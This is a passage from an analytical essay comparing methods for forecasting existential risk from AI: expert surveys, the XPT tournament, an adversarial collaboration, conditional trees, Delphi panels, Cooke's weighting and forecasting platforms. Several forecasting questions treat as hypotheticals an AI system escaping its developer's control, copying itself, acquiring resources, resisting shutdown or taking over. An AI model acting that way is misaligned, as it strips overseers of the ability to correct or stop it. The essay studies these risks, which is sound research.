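The wording of milestones also causes disputes. Over 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a combined 96% probability that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast, but only because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams, which they consider a poor guide to whether AI can replace workers. ESPAI's tasks are often closer to real work but harder to judge. People could disagree about whether a paper is "high-quality" or whether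 a song is indistinguishable from a new one by Taylor Swift.

### The tournament's results

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) provides a cleaner test because forecasts on 38 of its 172 questions could be checked against outcomes known by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines those 38 questions. Superforecasters and domain experts (specialists answering questions in their own field) were almost equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be chance.

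Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
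| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these four outcomes were independent, together they would favour the domain experts by a factor of about 65 (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7). But the same improvements in language models contributed to all four, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Any one of them alone favours the experts by a factor of between two and four.

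The experts' advantage over the superforecasters on AI may partly reflect optimism about technology in general. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate technology, but on climate technology both groups were too optimistic, so the experts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

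Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts, which supports averaging survey answers. But individual forecasters did worse than two very simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no change would also put the risk of extinction at zero, and it would score well as long as extinction did not happen.

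Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. A weak connection could still exist, because 38 questions measure a person's forecasting skill only roughly. So far, though, the results don't show that better forecasters are either more or less worried about existential risk.

More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and domain experts at 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the actual outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given it about 1.1 times the probability that the experts did.

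The Forecasting Research Institute has since found signs of the same error in LEAP, its newer panel of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's monthly surveys, which ask computer scientists, economists and technologists about AI's capabilities and effects. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The public would presumably do worse, since Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the panel's forecasts.

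### From capability to catastrophe

It is tempting to conclude that experts who underestimate AI's progress must also underestimate its danger. The arithmetic supports this only up to a point. Leaving aside disasters from weaker AI, a person's estimate of the risk this century is

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(HLMI by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100, given HLMI by then).

Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 60% chance of arriving by 2100 and catastrophe a 10% chance if it does. The overall risk is 6%. If HLMI were certain to arrive and the second probability stayed the same, the overall risk would rise only to 10%. An error about whether HLMI can be controlled could matter far more. If the chance of catastrophe given HLMI were 50%, the overall risk would be 30%, and if it were 0.1%, the overall risk would be 0.06%. The XPT's AI benchmarks were about capability, so they test the judgement whose errors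 can change the overall risk less.

The two judgements are partly linked, because faster progress leaves less time to learn how to control AI. But researchers don't seem to connect them closely, since their estimates of the chance of catastrophe barely changed in 2023 when their forecast date for HLMI moved much earlier.

A better test would use near-term questions whose answers should change people's minds about the risk. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters to find such questions. The interviews produced 75, and the researchers measured how informative each would be about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

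Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 5% and would raise it to 8% if AI won gold at the Olympiad, which they consider 9% likely. To be consistent, they must lower it to about 4.7% if AI doesn't win. Suppose they also see a 10% chance that an AI system will escape its developer's control and cause a major disaster within five years, and would raise the risk of extinction to 30% if that happened. They must then lower it to about 2.2% if it doesn't happen. The question about control is far more informative, because either answer would change their estimate considerably.

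A correct prediction about a near-term loss of control would be some evidence for the forecaster's picture of AI, but it wouldn't directly test the 5% estimate. Two people could agree on every forecast up to 2030 and still disagree about whether humanity would recover from a much worse event.

### The case for ignoring the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, and they don't object in principle to giving unique events a probability. But they argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, so it must be able to explain any probability it uses to support the restrictions. They see three ways to provide that explanation and conclude that all of them fail for AI.

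A forecaster can reason from a reference class of past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that choosing the class always involves judgement, and that AI differs from other subjects only in degree. For car accidents, the choice might change an insurer's estimate by 20%. No country had left the eurozone, so the comparisons for that are looser, but a forecaster can still count failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, none of which bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

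A forecaster can also calculate from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. They extrapolate how often large impacts occur from records of thousands of small ones, and they use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Forecasters have no comparable theory for AI, because the unknowns are about technology and politics. The best-known models assume that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a brain, and they don't address loss of control.

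That leaves personal judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a good record on elections isn't evidence of skill at forecasting AI risk, that accuracy scores barely change when a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks, and that the outcome will be known too late to help. They note that even after months of debate, the XPT's participants gave estimates that differed by factors of a hundred or more, and mostly supported them with ordinary speculation. In their view, averaging the answers to a survey can't fix this, because respondents may share the same biases.

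The premises about past cases and theory still hold. Grace and colleagues write that there are no established methods for such judgements. The premise about skill also holds for forecasts of extinction itself, and the XPT results further support it. Short-term accuracy in the XPT was not associated with either low or high estimates of risk, so it gives a government no reason to prefer one over the other.

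Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing when they argue that, if anyone's numbers deserve attention, forecasting specialists' do more than AI experts', because past research found that domain experts forecast worse. In the XPT, superforecasters and experts were equally accurate overall, and the superforecasters did worse on AI.

They also argue that estimates of extinction are probably too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and those who fear it have reason to take up forecasting. They add that the logarithmic score leads cautious forecasters to give higher estimates, because the penalty for saying 0% and being wrong is infinite. But the logarithmic score is proper, so it doesn't reward inflated answers. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% gets the best expected score by stating the mean, 5.05%, which is high only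 compared with a typical value such as the geometric mean, 1%. ESPAI's respondents weren't scored in any case. Selection may still inflate their answers, but the errors measured so far in AI forecasts have been underestimates, although those forecasts were about progress rather than danger.

### What policy can rest on

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace accepts much of this criticism. She sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and would rather use them to prompt urgent analysis than act on the exact numbers. But she disagrees that a government can do without them. She argues that deciding to rush a technology or regulate it carefully is a bet on the size of the benefits and harms, so the alternative to researchers' guesses is the unacknowledged guesses of whoever makes the decision.

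Grace is right that governments can't avoid guessing, but that doesn't make the researchers' guesses good. She claims only that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than an official's. The XPT gives this some support on short-term questions, where experts and superforecasters beat educated members of the public by a wide margin. The typical member of the public would have placed at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants. Nobody can measure whether this advantage extends to forecasts of extinction.

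Her other reply is that surveys can refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, which would be reassuring if it were true. They can do so even if every respondent's number is badly wrong, because the claim is about what researchers believe. Narayanan and Kapoor say that policymakers should ignore surveys that simply present combined figures. That goes too far, since a minister who has heard that the experts are unconcerned needs to know that this is false. But the minister only needs to know that many researchers see a serious risk, and a precise average adds little to that.

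People disagree most sharply about what to do when nobody knows the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader replied in a comment below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader added that policies should also help if the risk is high.

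Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their defence that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. This is a respectable political principle about who must produce evidence before a government acts, but it has nothing to do with whether forecasts are reliable. Following it does little harm when a mistaken delay can be corrected later, whereas the harm from a delay could be permanent if the risk is extinction. Their own forecast that restrictions would backfire also has no reference class, theory or track record behind it, so by their standard it needs justification as much as ESPAI's 5% does.

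Another reader raised a problem that would remain even if the probabilities were accurate. A government choosing a policy needs to know how much the policy would change the risk, and a single probability doesn't contain that information. For asteroids, astronomers can state the risk if nobody intervenes, then subtract whatever a deflection mission would achieve. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a product that works. An answer of 5% to ESPAI's question already includes whatever precautions the respondent expects. If a respondent gives 5% because they expect strict regulation, a government would be wrong to treat the low number as a reason not to regulate.

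Some policies make sense at both ends of the range. A duty to report serious AI accidents, for instance, costs little if the risk is negligible and could give an early warning if it is 10%. But such measures may be far too weak if the risk is 10%, and measures strong enough for that case, such as a halt to the most advanced research, would be very expensive if the risk is one in a million. A government can delay the choice while it gathers evidence, but it then risks acting too late.

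## Other ways to obtain and combine judgements

Each ESPAI respondent estimates a probability working alone, often within seconds, and earns $50 whatever the answer. Researchers have tried to improve on this by paying people for accuracy, having them argue with those who disagree, repeating the questions, testing the experts' skill, or looking for nearer events that would show who is right.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

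Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because forecasters wait too long to learn how accurate they were. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Karger and Tetlock help to run, tried a different design in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022.

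FRI recruited 169 people. Just over half were superforecasters, who had earned that title by accurately forecasting elections, prices and protests over a year or two. The rest were experts who had published or worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or other dangers, and only about thirty of them specialised in AI. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, according to the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). They defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

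The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made their forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, then revise again.
4. Each team read other teams' forecasts and made final changes.

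Participants explained their forecasts at every stage, and FRI gave prizes for good explanations. They wrote more than five million words.

For questions about the years after 2030, FRI used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts, then predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and scored better the closer those predictions were. This is meant to reward honest effort, but a participant who has spotted a danger that everyone else missed gains nothing by reporting it, because the score depends on predicting what the others believe, even when they are wrong.

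Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives these medians. The last two rows cover the 20% of each group who best predicted other people's forecasts.

| Group | Over 10% of people die, by 2030 | Over 10% die, by 2100 | Extinction by 2030 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 2.13% | 0.0001% | 0.38% |
| AI experts (30 on deaths, 29 on extinction) | 0.35% | 12% | 0.02% | 3% |
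| 16 best-scoring superforecasters | 0.001% | 1.82% | 0.0001% | 0.088% |
| 5 best-scoring AI experts | 0.03% | 3% | 0.0003% | 0.24% |

The AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups gave almost identical estimates, around 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, so general pessimism among the experts doesn't explain the gap. *The Extinction Tournament* notes that the groups agreed wherever there was clear past data and disagreed about events that had never happened.

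The two groups also differed only moderately about AI's future abilities. According to Karger, the experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the superforecasters expected one by 2060. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2–3%. The superforecasters seem to have expected that AI would become capable but that society would adopt it slowly.

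Although superforecasters gave low estimates of existential risk from AI, both they and the experts gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks.

Morris writes that FRI had expected the groups to converge, but after months of debate they still disagreed nearly as much as at the start on the questions where they differed most, including extinction from AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they didn't expect a result that could embarrass them. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

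Hadshar warns against relying on the table's bottom two rows as evidence that better forecasters see less danger. Superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have often discussed forecasting together. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts. The row for the best-scoring experts describes five people.

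One of the follow-up results is also ambiguous. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070 and to give the probability of human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 1%. In the main tournament, the same people's median for extinction caused by AI was 0.225%. Hadshar reads this as a more than fourfold increase. But the follow-up question didn't specify AI as the cause, and the superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1%. If they took the question literally, the arrival of AGI may not have changed their estimate.

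### Criticisms of the tournament

Anchoring on the estimates supplied with the questions is unlikely to explain the superforecasters' low figures. Critics suspected that participants had adjusted those estimates instead of forming their own, and this may well have happened. But most of the published estimates of extinction or existential catastrophe from AI that Hadshar lists are above 1%, including 10% from the philosopher Toby Ord, so anchoring on them would have raised the superforecasters' figures.

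The choice of experts is a more serious problem. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he met in the tournament. Another participant, on the other side of the debate, complained that most of the people worried about AI had only a superficial grasp of machine learning. The two may have met different experts, since each team saw only part of the tournament, but both complaints are reasons for caution about a median of 29 answers.

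The same participant thought the online platform was poorly suited to working through the details of a disagreement. Participants also had to answer dozens of shorter-term questions on subjects from nuclear weapons to democracy, so the five million words may include little about any single argument. Participants could therefore have failed to converge because debate doesn't change minds about AI, or because the XPT had too little debate.

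The forecasts are also old. Participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

### An adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a second project in April and May 2023 to find out why the two sides had not moved. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to discover what their disagreement depends on. The institute recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven concerned experts, whom it found through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and through the wider effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and proposed "cruxes", near-term events that would change their minds about the risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

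The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that their changes had nothing to do with arguments made during the project. FRI tested four explanations for the remaining gap.

| Explanation | What the project found | FRI's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The participants were careless or misunderstood each other | They put in many hours and could summarise each other's arguments well | Moderate evidence against |
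| They expect different things by 2030 | One of the best cruxes would close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap | Explains little |
| They expect different things later on | They agree that powerful AI will probably arrive by 2100 but not on how soon it displaces humans | Substantial evidence for |
| They see the world differently | Sceptics start from how slowly the world usually changes, the concerned group from how often intelligent species have wiped out others | Evidence for |

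The evidence on misunderstanding is incomplete. A reader of FRI's summary noticed that the sceptics, in describing the concerned group's position, left out its first point, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Still, 80 hours is about three hundred times as long as the typical ESPAI respondent spends on the whole questionnaire. If a lack of time or information were the main cause of disagreement, the gap should have shrunk more than it did.

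One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, a research group that measures AI progress, or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. According to Rodriguez and Harris, the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. To be consistent, they should lower it only to about 0.09% if it didn't, so by their own estimates the result will probably change their forecast very little.

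The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or a severe fall in human well-being. Both thought AI would very probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is therefore about timing, which an average of estimates for 2100 does not show.

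Another reader argued that if people with excellent forecasting records aren't persuaded by an argument, it is probably a bad one. That point would be stronger if the superforecasters had earned their records on questions like this one rather than on short-term events. In the XPT, their forecasts about AI were also less accurate than the experts'. The sceptics' arguments didn't persuade the concerned group either.

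For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. Learning from well-informed colleagues is sensible, but people who do so tend to make the same errors.

FRI chose participants because they disagreed, so averaging their answers would be meaningless. The project can explain why their opinions differ but can't provide a better overall probability.

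### Conditional trees

In the XPT, experts and superforecasters often gave similar short-term forecasts despite disagreeing about extinction, so the outcomes could not show which group was right. McCaslin and colleagues developed conditional trees to find better questions.

Each interview took about an hour. The interviewer asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then for events at successive dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, that would substantially change that probability. Each event had to be at least 10% likely. The interviewee picked a few and, for each, gave the probability of extinction if it happened. Staff then turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their estimate of extinction risk if it did or did not happen. Anyone who had inspired one of the most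 valuable questions won $1,000.

One simple measure of how informative a question is compares the expected squared change in the forecast with the largest possible value. If *p* is the current probability of extinction, *c* the probability of the nearer event, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ the revised probabilities of extinction if it does or doesn't happen, the share of the uncertainty that the question removes is

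[*c*(*p*₁ – *p*)² + (1 – *c*)(*p*₀ – *p*)²] / [*p*(1 – *p*)].

In the earlier example of someone who puts the probability of extinction at 5%, the question about gold at the Olympiad removes about 0.2% of the uncertainty, and the question about an AI system escaping control removes about 15%.

By the researchers' own measure, questions from the interviews that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The most informative question concerned AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 without an effective response, and removed 6.3% of the uncertainty. Another, on whether AI systems would by 2030 do something like freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year, removed 3.6%. The best platform question removed 0.3%.

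The comparison rests on eight forecasters, who spent a minute or less on some of their answers. It is also slightly unfair to the platforms, which choose questions because people find them interesting, not because the answers would help predict extinction. The most informative event is itself a disaster, so governments that waited for it would get their warning late.

Conditional trees add to a survey a list of things to watch and a record of how each forecaster said they would react to them. They don't produce a better estimate of extinction risk, and the 21 experts interviewed could not have supplied one, since the researchers found them through personal recommendations and 13 of them put the risk above 10%.

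### The Delphi method

RAND researchers developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get the benefits of a group discussion without letting senior or forceful people dominate it. Experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. This lets them correct a misreading of the question, or change their minds without embarrassment if they read a good argument.

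The 2026 Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* had three rounds, from September to November 2025. In the first round, 272 experts from 37 countries divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they had relevant knowledge of. Before the second and third rounds, they saw charts of the group's ratings and other participants' anonymous comments, and could revise their own ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

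The experts rated each risk twice, once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they were and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions. With precautions, the estimated chance of a catastrophe by 2030 fell from 21.5% to 12% for AI with dangerous capabilities and from about 17% to 9% for misaligned AI. ESPAI doesn't separate these cases, so the Delphi format is more useful to a government deciding whether precautions would help.

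The study doesn't yield a probability of existential catastrophe. Its worst category has no upper limit, so it puts a cyberattack costing just over $100 billion together with the end of humanity. It also stops in 2030. Nor can anyone get a total by combining the 24 risks. If 18 of them each had exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 – 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

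If a single event would set off all 18 risks, their joint probability would be 10%. The study included no question about how the risks were connected, and it warns against inferring a joint probability.

Repeated rounds did not produce agreement on the worst outcomes. The experts differed most over the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record. They specialised in AI risk, some had nominated themselves, and they rated only subjects they knew about. According to the study, all of this may have raised the estimates. Feedback can correct a misreading, but it can't add the views of people outside the panel, and it gives panellists another chance to copy each other.

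### Cooke's classical model

ESPAI counts every respondent equally because its organisers have no evidence about who forecasts well. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to gather such evidence in the 1980s. In his classical model, since used for risks such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions, experts first answer test questions whose true values those running the study know or will soon learn.

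For each question, an expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of being below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Let *p*ᵢ be these expected shares and *s*ᵢ the shares observed over *N* questions. The mismatch is

*I* = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ),

and the calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, which statisticians approximate by comparing 2*NI* with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

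Suppose there are 20 test questions. The true answers fall in Anna's four bands 2, 8, 8 and 2 times, close to the ideal of 1, 9, 9 and 1, so her score is about 0.62. They fall in each of Ben's bands 5 times, so half lie outside ranges that should have contained nine in ten of them. He is badly overconfident, and his score is about 0.00014.

A well-calibrated expert can still give ranges too wide to be useful, so Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges. The product is the expert's weight, except that anyone whose calibration falls below a chosen cut-off gets a weight of zero. The organisers then use these weights to average the experts' answers to the real questions. Ben would have almost no influence, because his calibration score is over four thousand times lower than Anna's and narrower ranges could not plausibly make up for that.

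In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke re-examined 33 applications. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in all but one when they scored the combined forecasts on the same test questions that had set the weights. On test questions they had held back, the performance-weighted forecasts were much more precise than the equally weighted ones but somewhat less well calibrated, even though the test questions in these fields resemble the real ones.

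For AI, an organiser could write test questions about each kind of knowledge that the forecast needs. Experts could predict an unreleased model's score on a new test of ability, how often a system will resist shutdown in an unpublished safety evaluation, or how many months a government will take to turn a proposed AI rule into law. Each answer is a number that will be known within a year or two but that experts can't yet look up.

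None of the test questions measures judgement about extinction. Cooke's weights help if the people who are well calibrated on those questions are also well calibrated on extinction. In the XPT, accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to estimates of long-term risk. If the same is true of other experts, performance weights would remove careless respondents but barely change the average estimate of extinction risk. They would also make the average noisier, because it would rely on fewer people. The method would still be worth trying on a few hundred ESPAI respondents, because a large change in the average would be informative.

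### Forecasting platforms and small teams

On Metaculus, anyone can register, give a probability and change it at any time. The site combines the forecasts, giving recent ones more weight, and scores users when a question resolves. The results of surveys and all the methods above go out of date, but forecasts on a platform like this can be updated within hours of news. ESPAI took 21 months to publish its latest answers.

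The Metaculus figures for AI risk that Hadshar collected, now several years old, were 3.99% for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 and 1.9% for extinction. Taken at face value, they imply that nearly half of such catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about 18% for the XPT superforecasters' medians and 25% for the AI experts'. Hadshar cautions that definitions vary between sources, but Metaculus users appear to have thought extinction more likely, relative to a lesser catastrophe, than either of the other groups did.

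Forecasting platforms' rewards work poorly for questions about extinction. Few users expect to be alive when the forecasts are scored in 2100. On a market that uses real money, nobody could collect on a bet on extinction, so someone who believes the risk is high has no financial reason to say so.

Small teams allow more discussion. Samotsvety's forecasters, who have strong track records, give individual estimates, compare their reasoning and publish a combined number. In September 2022, the group gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, provided that no other catastrophe came first. XPT superforecasters, who also have strong records, gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Both figures could be right, since a takeover need not kill anyone, but I doubt that definitions explain a more than tenfold gap, so choosing forecasters by track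 record evidently isn't enough to produce agreement.

Comparing platforms and groups can also show a narrower outcome with a higher probability than a broader one, as in ESPAI's answers. Metaculus's 1.9% for extinction from AI was higher than the XPT superforecasters' 1% for extinction from any cause. The XPT superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI was higher than the 0.12% that FRI's sceptics gave to existential catastrophe from AI, which includes extinction. Different people gave these answers, but anyone who compiles a table of risks from the most convenient source for each row can end up with probabilities that are inconsistent with each other.

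The same thing can happen within a single platform, because each question attracts different users and some never return to update their answers. If long-standing users forecast extinction years ago and more worried newcomers answer a question about extinction from AI, the forecast for extinction from AI may end up higher than the forecast for extinction from any cause. On a market, a trader could profit by betting on the broader event and against the narrower one, but would have to tie up money for decades to earn very little. Asking the same people both questions in a tournament, as the XPT did, makes such reversals easier to spot and correct.

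### Which faults remain

The table rates how far each method removes the faults of a plain survey. The ratings are rough judgements, and a better-funded version of any method could improve some of its ratings. No method removes the faults in the last three rows. Combining methods would help with the other faults, for example by giving test questions and a Delphi round to a random sample of ESPAI's respondents. But the six methods recruit from overlapping groups of people, so their results can all contain the same error.

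| Fault of the plain survey | XPT | Adversarial collaboration | Conditional trees | Delphi | Cooke's model | Platforms and teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People answer in seconds | Mostly removed | Mostly removed | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| The event is loosely defined | Mostly removed | Partly | Mostly removed | Partly | No | Partly |
| Nobody has to give reasons | Removed | Removed | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
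| Skilled and unskilled forecasters count equally | Partly | No | No | No | Mostly removed | Partly |
| Results go out of date | No | No | No | No | No | Mostly removed |
| The people who answer may not represent those with relevant knowledge | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Participants may share the same error | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Nobody can check forecasts of extinction against outcomes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
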